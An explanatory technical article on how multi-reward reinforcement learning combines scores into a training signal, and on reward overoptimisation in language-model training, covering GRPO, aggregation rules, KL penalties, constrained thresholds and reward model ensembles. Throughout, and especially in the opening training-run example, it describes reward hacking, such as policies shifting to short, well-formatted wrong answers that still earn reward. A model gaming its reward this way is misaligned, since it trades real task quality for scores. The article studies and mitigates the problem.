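# Training instability and capability loss in reinforcement learning from multiple rewards

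## How several rewards become one training signal

Reinforcement learning from multiple rewards scores a language model's answers on several criteria, such as correctness, format, length and safety, and adjusts the model to increase some combination of the scores. The combined score can keep rising while the model's results on a separate test fall, and the rule for combining the scores affects how far those results fall.

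*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small training run on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had shifted to short, well-formatted wrong answers, which still earned the format and length rewards.

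The effect of the rule is clearest when only the weights differ. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on hard mathematics with two rewards, one for the correct answer and one for any negative answer, to imitate a faulty grader. With equal weights, the trained model solved 4.1% of held-out problems within four attempts, down from 7.6% before training. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it solved 61.6%. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B ended at only 4.0% with those same unequal weights, so the rule can work in one run and fail in another.

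### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several answers, called *rollouts*, to each one. The rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. Group sizes vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm most of this field now uses, drew 64 rollouts per question, while *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) drew 16 for medical and scientific questions and 4 for tasks that involve calling software tools.

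Each rollout then receives several separate scores, each called a *reward channel*. For example, a rollout might get 1 for correctness, 0 for length and 1 for format. *Aggregation* is the rule that combines these scores into the single number the update needs, usually through a weighted sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical sum for reasoning tasks, which adds weighted rewards for the answer, the intermediate steps and the format, then subtracts weighted penalties for unsafe content and length.

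A raw reward is a poor guide to how the policy should change, because a reward of 0.5 may be high for a hard prompt and low for an easy one. Training algorithms therefore use the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than a baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits each update by clipping the change in the policy's probabilities. In language-model training, PPO's baseline comes from a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict the reward. The value model is often about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and compute. It also has to make a prediction at every token, although the reward is usually given only at the last one.

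Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops the value model and compares each rollout with the others in its group. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a group of answers with rewards 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.414, so the advantages are 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91. Training will make the answer that scored 0.5 less likely, because the rest of the group did better on average and its advantage is therefore negative. If the other answers had all scored 0, the same answer would have had a large positive advantage.

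Several properties of this formula matter when there is more than one reward. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, does not change the advantages, because only the relative gaps between rollouts count. If every rollout in a group has the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that group (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes large advantages. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is 3.87, whereas if eight are correct, each has an advantage of 1. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a possible benefit of this bias. A lone success on a question that the policy nearly always fails may be worth learning from, and dropping the standard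 deviation, as one variant of GRPO does, gives such questions less weight.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate depends on how the standard deviation in its denominator is calculated. Some programs divide the sum of squared deviations by the number of rollouts, and others divide it by one less than that number. For two rollouts scoring 0 and 1, the first method gives advantages of −1 and 1, and the second gives −0.71 and 0.71. For a fixed group size, the choice rescales every advantage by the same factor and doesn't change their order, so it matters mostly when comparing worked examples from different papers. It can matter more if an aggregation rule treats large and small values differently.

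With advantages in hand, the program updates the policy. In the ordinary version of GRPO every token of a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, so a wrong answer lowers the probability of all its tokens, including those in the steps that were right. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer version that scores each reasoning step and gives a token the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that end at or after it. Either way, token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes the quantity

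$$\min\big[s_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta\,D_{i,t}.$$

The program averages these quantities over the tokens of each rollout, then over the group and the prompts, and adjusts the policy to raise the result. The ratio $s_{i,t}$ is the probability the policy now gives to token $t$ divided by the probability it gave when it generated the rollout. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ for a good rollout, or below $1-\varepsilon$ for a bad one. It has an effect only when the program makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* reports a single update per batch, which is computed while the ratio is still 1.

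The last term is the *KL penalty*, a cost on moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. For each token GRPO estimates the distance as

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1,$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the token. The estimate is zero when they agree and about 0.19 when the policy gives the token twice the reference probability. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and in the medical and scientific runs of Montero and colleagues, but only 0.001 in their tool-calling runs.

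PPO training usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly into the objective. This separation is useful when training with several rewards because the penalty does not pass through the aggregation rule or the group comparison, and no reward channel can offset it before the advantage is computed. The reference model is not always fixed for a whole run, however. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that resets it to the current policy at the start of each round, so the policy can drift a long way over several rounds while incurring only a small KL penalty in each.

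The loop then starts again with fresh prompts, and the program periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the policy that researchers can test later. Montero and colleagues saved one every 50 steps over 300 steps and scored each on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health questions. They report both the best and the last scores, and the gap between them is the *late-training decline*. This decline can wipe out most of the best score. At seven billion parameters, one aggregation rule fell from 0.192 to 0.022 on average over five runs, while their own rule, a *soft minimum* that gives low scores extra influence, fell from 0.214 to 0.152. Choosing the best of six checkpoints using the same questions that supply the score inflates the best score slightly through luck, but not enough to explain a drop from 0.192 to 0.022.

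### Where the rewards come from

The oldest source of reward for this kind of training is a *reward model*, a network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. A reward model can score nearly any text, but it will be wrong about some of it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that picked the better answer in 60 to 75% of held-out pairs, the same range they give for agreement between human annotators.

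Automatic checks are narrower but much more exact. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run code against tests, count tokens, or look for required fields in the required order. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used such checks in all its experiments. The mathematics runs gave 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The coding runs scored the share of tests passed, with separate rewards for length and for code that ran without errors. In the tool-calling runs, the format check gave 0 or 1, but the correctness score ran from −3 to 3, so in a plain sum correctness could move the total by six points and format by one. This difference in influence comes from the scoring scales and need not reflect a decision that correctness should matter six times as much.

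An exact check can correctly measure an answer's format or length and still miss what its designer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a format reward can produce answers that fill in a template, and that a length penalty may discourage reasoning the problem needs.

Rubrics are used when quality has several parts that no program can verify. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and a language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Montero and colleagues used between 5 and 17 criteria per prompt, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini mark each as met or not met, and kept each criterion as a separate channel. In two comparison runs they combined the criteria earlier, once through a weighted sum and once by asking the judge for a single overall score. An overall score still aggregates the criteria, but this happens inside the judge, where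 nobody can inspect the weights.

These sources can supply several numbers for one answer, either as estimates of the same quality or as measurements of different qualities, and the two cases call for different treatment. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. Such a *reward model ensemble* gives five estimates of the same quality. When the estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, and it is reasonable to average them or trust the lowest. Correctness and length are different qualities, so a correct answer that is too long can score 1 for correctness and 0 for length without either score being wrong. Averaging the two scores sets how much length counts against correctness, even if nobody chose that weighting deliberately.

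The cases differ in whether perfect scoring would remove the disagreement. Perfect reward models in an ensemble would agree on every answer, but correctness and length would still disagree.

Rubric channels are awkward because their criteria cover different qualities but one fallible judge scores them all. A low score may therefore mean that the answer lacks the quality or that the judge misread the answer. Montero and colleagues concede that their rule, which concentrates on the lowest scores, treats both cases the same way.

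### Four rollouts, three spreads

Suppose the policy generates four rollouts, A to D, for one mathematics problem with a length limit. A is correct but too long, B and C are short but wrong, and D is both wrong and too long.

| Rollout | Correctness | Length compliance | Spread across the two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
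| **Mean** | 0.25 | 0.5 | |
| **Spread across the four rollouts** | 0.433 | 0.5 | |

Every spread here is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by the number of values. For correctness, the squared distances from the mean add up to 0.75. Dividing by the four values gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. An equal-weight sum of the two channels gives A, B and C one point each, so an algorithm that receives only this total cannot rank the one correct answer above the other two.

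Many proposed improvements are described in terms of variance, which is the square of a standard deviation, but the term does not refer to the same quantity in all of them.

Each column of the table shows the spread *across rollouts* within one channel. GDPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, equalises these spreads through *per-channel normalisation*. It subtracts the group mean from each channel and divides by the channel's standard deviation, so that each channel has a spread of 1 before they are added up. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this amounts to multiplying each reward's weight by one over its spread on that prompt. In the table, the weight on correctness would be multiplied by 2.31 and the weight on length by 2, so correctness would count slightly more relative to length than before.

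*DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) weights each normalised channel in proportion to its standard deviation, on the argument that a channel whose scores vary more carries a stronger learning signal. In the table, this gives length a weight of 0.54 and the other channel 0.46. The argument is weaker for pass-or-fail rewards, because their standard deviation depends only on the share of rollouts that pass, and peaks at 0.5 when half of them do. Length has the larger standard deviation here because two of the four answers happened to be short, which has no bearing on how much length matters. A judge that decided by coin toss would also produce a standard deviation close to the maximum, even though its scores would be pure noise.

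Each row shows the spread *across channels* within one rollout. Montero and colleagues penalise this spread with RVPO, which puts the channels on a common scale and then marks a rollout down when some of its scores are much lower than others. But a bad answer can also have a small spread, and D has the smallest in the table because it fails at everything. On the common scale, the spread is 1.37 for A, 0.79 for B and C, and 0.21 for D, so A, the only correct answer in the group, is also the most uneven. Whether A ends up ahead depends on how heavily the rule weighs unevenness against the average.

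The table does not show the spread *across ensemble members*, which requires several scores for a single cell. Suppose three reward models score the quality of rollout A as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The scores have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.08. One method that Coste and colleagues tested subtracts a multiple of this variance from the mean, so the policy receives less reward for answers on which the reward models disagree. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the same penalty as a measure of uncertainty, and mainly criticizes the memory and computation that an ensemble requires.

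The formula for that penalty, a mean minus some multiple of a variance, also approximates RVPO when the scores lie close together. Applied to an ensemble, it discounts a score that may be wrong, but applied to correctness and length, it discounts an answer for being better at one than at the other, even when both scores are exactly right. DVAO and RVPO both have "variance" in their full names, but they use different variances. DVAO raises a channel's weight when the scores in its column of the table have high variance, while RVPO lowers a rollout's score when the scores in its row do.

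## Why quality can fall while the reward keeps rising

A reward is an estimate of quality, and most estimates contain some error. If $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the error in its score, the reward is

$$U = V + X.$$

Training makes answers with a high $U$ more likely. These answers tend to be good but also overrated, because an error in an answer's favour raises $U$ just as real quality does. *Overoptimisation* is training that continues after a higher reward no longer means better quality.

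Selecting for error does not by itself make quality fall. Suppose that quality and error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution, and that the error averages zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that an answer with reward $u$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + (u - \mathbb{E}[V])\,\frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V)+\text{Var}(X)}.$$

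If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better than average. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the answer is only half a point better. In both cases the improvement in quality is smaller than the reward suggests, but answers with higher rewards are still better.

Quality can fall when these assumptions fail. The reward model's errors may be independent of quality but occasionally enormous, as discussed below with KL penalties. The errors may also depend on what the policy writes, and Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes answers longer than any in that data, and its reward keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect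 that most of the decline they measured comes from the policy leaving the range of answers the reward model learned from, but this is their interpretation of the curves, which they did not test separately. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the cause as an open question. Its candidates include reward models that cannot fit people's preferences, reward models that overfit their training data, and errors in training the policy.

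### The shape of the curve

Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. When they then trained a policy against a proxy using PPO without a KL penalty, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Because the gold model's scores are treated as the true quality, the experiment doesn't capture errors that arise when the labels themselves differ from what people want.

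They plotted the scores against the policy's distance from its starting point. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting policy give to an answer $y$, and the average runs over answers from the trained policy. If the trained policy gave each of its answers twice the original probability, the divergence would be $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Gao and colleagues used the square root, $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, and fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with

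$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The table uses $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, which are illustrative values and don't come from the paper's training runs.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Quality gain $R$ | Slope of the curve |
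|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 | 0.32 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 | 0 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 | −0.23 |
| 12.18 | 148 | 0 | −0.40 |

The slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, which shrinks as the distance grows, so improvement slows long before quality falls. Quality peaks where the slope reaches zero, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and returns to its starting level at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is always about 2.7 times the peak distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On that basis, a run that peaked at step 100 would be back at its starting quality near step 270. The proxy score doesn't show this decline because it keeps rising roughly linearly with $d$, although Gao and colleagues could not find a formula that fitted it well.

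Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, while one value of $\alpha$ fitted all sizes. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the best gain from 1.79 to 3.09. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started from a higher score and gained less.

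Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. The curve was $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which peaks halfway to the point where the gain disappears. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They chose it because it fitted better than the alternatives they tried, and its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it cannot be right near that point.

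*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with quality judged by GPT-4. The same formula fits these curves, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in quality, but not specifically the logarithm in the formula.

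Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

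where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. No method of training the reward model can get around this limit, because the data carry no information about the other answers.

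The useful KL divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 to it. Under the simplified form $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-$n$ and a method that tilts the policy's probabilities towards high-reward answers, so the rule still needs testing on full reinforcement learning runs. The gain in the formula levels off but never falls, so the formula can suggest where more optimisation stops helping but not how much damage would follow.

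Collecting new data during training may help more than collecting it all at the start. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate that retraining the reward model $k$ times on answers from the current policy would add a gain of $\beta d\log k$. With the illustrative coefficients, four rounds would add 2.48 at the distance where the gain from a single round peaks at 1.79. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but did not test either assumption over several rounds.

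### What a KL penalty limits

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves, which could keep it from passing the distance at which quality peaks. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping early. Policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score whatever the size of the penalty, so the penalty did not improve answers at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings.

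The penalty also limits only an average, so it can miss a rare but extreme change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this matters when the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Even when these errors are independent of quality, the answers with the highest rewards can be barely better than average, because their rewards come almost entirely from error.

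Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error in the reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers raises its average reward by more than 1 point, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million answers also gains more than 1 point, at a divergence of about 0.00003. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, so their average quality barely changes. A policy can raise its average reward by any amount while its KL divergence approaches zero, if the errors it produces are rare and large enough.

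This is impossible when the error has light tails. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, making errors above 1,000 occur once in a thousand answers requires a divergence of about 0.99, and moving to still larger errors does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is unbounded, loosening the KL penalty can raise the optimal policy's quality without limit.

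Their evidence from two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, suggests that the scores of both have light tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, although its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for texts that this model scored unusually highly. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could therefore exploit these texts only with a very large KL divergence, although a stronger search might find worse ones.

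The proof requires errors to be independent of quality as well as light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only answers of middling quality have errors, and those errors average zero. Very high rewards then come mostly from middling answers with large positive errors, because the best answers have no errors to raise their scores. The researchers suspect that this kind of dependence explains the decline in the 2022 experiments, but acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

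The proof for heavy tails shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that training will reach one. A bounded reward, such as an automatic check that gives 0 or 1, can't have heavy tails, but it may still accept every answer of a faulty type. GRPO also limits the effect of an extreme score on a single update. In a group of 16 rollouts, no advantage can exceed 3.87, the value a lone success receives, however large the reward is. But the next update can reinforce the same kind of answer again.

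### When each reward has its own turning point

With several rewards, there may be no single point at which to stop training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched a reference answer, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. They measured true quality by averaging other automatic scores for the quality and variety of the text.

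The first experiments trained policies on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty. With each of the two rewards, the quality score rose and then fell. The reward value at the peak is called the *proxy point*. The wording reward is a fixed formula, so even a reward that doesn't come from a trained reward model can stop being useful beyond some value.

They then fitted a surface to the data from all these runs, showing quality as a function of both rewards. The highest point on the surface did not match the two separate proxy points. Training only on intent also changes the wording score, so the value at which intent stops helping partly depends on how the wording score changed in that run.

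A small invented example shows why the separate points can be too high. Let $a$ and $b$ be the amounts of the two rewards, and let quality be

$$Q = a + b - \tfrac12 a^2 - \tfrac12 b^2 - \tfrac12 ab.$$

The last term represents the damage from raising $a$ and $b$ together. If $b$ stays at 0, the best value of $a$ is 1, which gives a quality of 0.5, and the same holds for $b$ when $a$ stays at 0. Raising both to 1 also gives 0.5, so adding the second reward doesn't improve quality. The best combination sets both to 2/3, which gives 0.67. If the last term were positive, the best combination would set both $a$ and $b$ higher than their best separate values.

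The remedy from Moskovitz and colleagues is to make each proxy point a target. Their method keeps the policy as close as possible to its starting point, on condition that each reward reaches its threshold $\theta_i$. If $v_i$ is the policy's average score on reward $i$, the program works with the quantity

$$-\text{KL} + \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i-\theta_i).$$

Training updates the policy to raise this quantity and updates the weights $\mu_i$, known as *Lagrange multipliers*, to lower it. When a reward is below its threshold, its weight goes up, so the policy gets more credit for improving that reward. When the reward is above the threshold, its weight goes down.

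One method keeps each reward's weight between 0 and 1 and gives the remaining weight to staying close to the starting policy. With two rewards, the weights total 2, so if both rewards are weighted at 0.9, closeness gets 0.2. If both drop to 0.1, closeness gets 1.8, and training mostly pulls the policy back toward its starting point. A second version of the method allows reward weights between −1 and 1. A negative weight trains the policy to lower a reward that has passed its threshold, whereas a weight of zero only removes the incentive to raise it.

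Both versions beat ordinary PPO with fixed weights, and the one with negative weights finished slightly ahead. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers used ten runs to tune the fixed weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. In runs three times as long as planned, the constrained method was also more stable than PPO, whose best weights depended on run length. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, and thresholds from the joint surface worked better than the two separate proxy points. A third version, which maximised the weighted rewards but capped each at its threshold, did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable optimisation.

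The method needs access to the true measure of quality, because the rewards alone are not enough to set the thresholds. The researchers reduced the computation required with a search that adjusted the thresholds during one longer run, but the search still had to query the quality score. They also used GPT-2 and two rewards, whereas a modern system might use a much larger model and a dozen rubric criteria, and mapping the whole surface would then take far more data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a language-model reward model, but uses only one reward, so it does not address how thresholds interact.

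*Safe RLHF* (2023) also uses a learned multiplier, but to limit harm. It has one reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes the method as maximising helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below a chosen limit, with the multiplier rising whenever harm exceeds that limit. The limit reflects how much harm the designers will accept, whereas a proxy point marks where a score stops tracking quality. Helpfulness has no upper threshold, so the policy can still overoptimise the helpfulness model. It can also satisfy the limit with harmful answers if the cost model underestimates their harm.

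A limit on average harm also has the weakness that many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later variants that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or with a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores. Other work examines whether the alternating updates converge. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the standard guarantees for such updates apply to the average over a run and not to its final policy. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two algorithms that learn from human preferences without fitting a reward model. Omitting the reward model removes one source of error, but someone still has to choose the limit.

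### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek limited how long its reasoning model trained on its least reliable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a final reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. This stage used rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic prompts, and reward models for helpfulness or safety on general prompts. DeepSeek included the general prompts and their preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because more training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

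In an appendix, *DeepSeek-R1* plots a training run with the helpfulness reward model in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to biases and inaccuracies in the reward model. The plot is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, since training on general prompts might weaken coding even if the reward were accurate. Distinguishing the two explanations would require repeating the run on the same prompts with a more accurate reward model.

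DeepSeek had already tried to remove some of the flaws in its helpfulness reward model. It built the model from 66,000 pairs of answers, had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to make the reward model less likely to favour long ones. Even so, the company was not confident enough to use the reward for the whole stage.

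The finished model showed no sign of the coding decline. Over the final stage, its Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Accuracy on a Chinese factual test fell from 66.9 to 63.7. These figures cover all 1,700 steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the last 400 or establish whether 400 was the best number.

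A step limit is cruder than the thresholds of Moskovitz and colleagues, because the same number of steps can move a policy by very different amounts. But it is easy to apply, and the KL penalty would probably not have limited the policy's drift enough here. In the first reinforcement learning stage, the penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. The final stage kept most of those settings, so the policy could drift as it can in iterative GRPO.

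### Whether another reward helps

Adding a reward can remove an exploit if the answers that exploit the old reward score badly on the new one. A length penalty, for example, can cancel a reward model's bias towards long answers. But the new reward has its own errors, and the policy can gain reward by exploiting whichever error is easiest to reach. The policy can exploit even an exact reward, as it did in the mathematics run at the start of the previous section by giving short, well-formatted wrong answers.

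Averaging the scores in an ensemble like that of Coste and colleagues can cancel some of the models' separate mistakes. But when the reward is a sum of scores for different qualities, an error in the safety score is unlikely to offset one in the helpfulness score. If one score has heavy-tailed errors, adding independent scores with light-tailed errors leaves the total heavy-tailed, because one extreme score can outweigh all the others.

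The 2024 work on direct alignment comes closest to testing a correction directly. It added a length correction to the training objective to counter one known bias. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The method has no explicit reward model, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of adding a reward channel.

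The gains in the GPT-2 experiment came from the thresholds and changing weights, not from having two rewards, because ordinary PPO used the same two and did worse. A new reward can remove an exploit only if it applies to the prompts where the exploit occurs. In the DeepSeek case, correctness checks scored answers to reasoning prompts and preference models scored answers to general ones, so a correctness check could not lower the score of a flattering but poor answer to a general question.

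Splitting the comparison data among several reward models may do fairly little harm. Under the simplified rule from Aouad and colleagues, dividing 300,000 comparisons among four reward models would lower the achievable gain for each by about 6%. They tested one reward model at a time, so the estimate excludes any interaction between the four. Interaction is probably the larger problem, since adding a reward can move the turning points of those already in use, and thresholds or step limits chosen before the addition would need retesting.

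## Combining several reward models of the same goal

An ensemble of reward models can keep a policy from exploiting one member's mistakes, but only if the other members do not share them.

### Agreement on familiar answers

Many settings of a reward model's weights fit the same preference data about equally well, and random details of training, such as the order of the examples, determine which setting the model reaches. These settings give similar scores to answers that resemble the data but can give very different scores to other answers.

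Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models of the same goal differ, using T5, a family of Google language models. They pretrained five copies from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy at judging summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models built from different pretrained copies each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

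As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less correlated, particularly when the KL penalty was weak. Disagreement between reward models therefore tends to grow as the policy moves towards unfamiliar answers, where overoptimisation is most likely.

Raw scores, however, can exaggerate how much reward models disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) shows that ten identically configured reward models gave widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. But preference training only teaches a reward model the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so it could add 5 to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data just as well. Eisenstein and colleagues limited such shifts with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

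### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ from $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i,\qquad R_{\text{min}}=\min_i R_i,$$

$$R_{\text{var}}=R_{\text{mean}}-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i-R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

They call the minimum *worst-case optimisation* and the mean with a variance penalty *uncertainty-weighted optimisation*. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the cost of disagreement.

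Suppose three reward models score answer X as (3, 3, 3) and answer Y as (6, 2, 2).

| Rule | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3.33 | Y |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | X |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.05$ | 3 | 3.16 | Y |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda=0.5$ | 3 | 1.56 | X |

Y's squared distances from its mean are 7.11, 1.78 and 1.78, so its variance is 3.56. X's variance is 0. Y's mean is 0.33 higher than X's, so the penalty puts X ahead once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.33/3.56, or about 0.094. If the 6 is a mistake, the penalty prevents the policy from exploiting it, but if the two scores of 2 are mistakes, the penalty discards a better answer.

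Using the lowest score from the reward models protects against overestimates as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. This method has no coefficient to tune, but a single mistakenly low score gives a good answer a low reward.

The effect of the variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles Y's lead on the mean but quadruples the variances, so the threshold for $\lambda$ falls to 0.047. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation instead, which grows in proportion to the scores. A variance penalty can also rank an answer below one that every reward model scores lower. An answer with scores of (10, 4, 4) beats X on all three reward models, but with $\lambda=0.5$ its score after the penalty is only 2.

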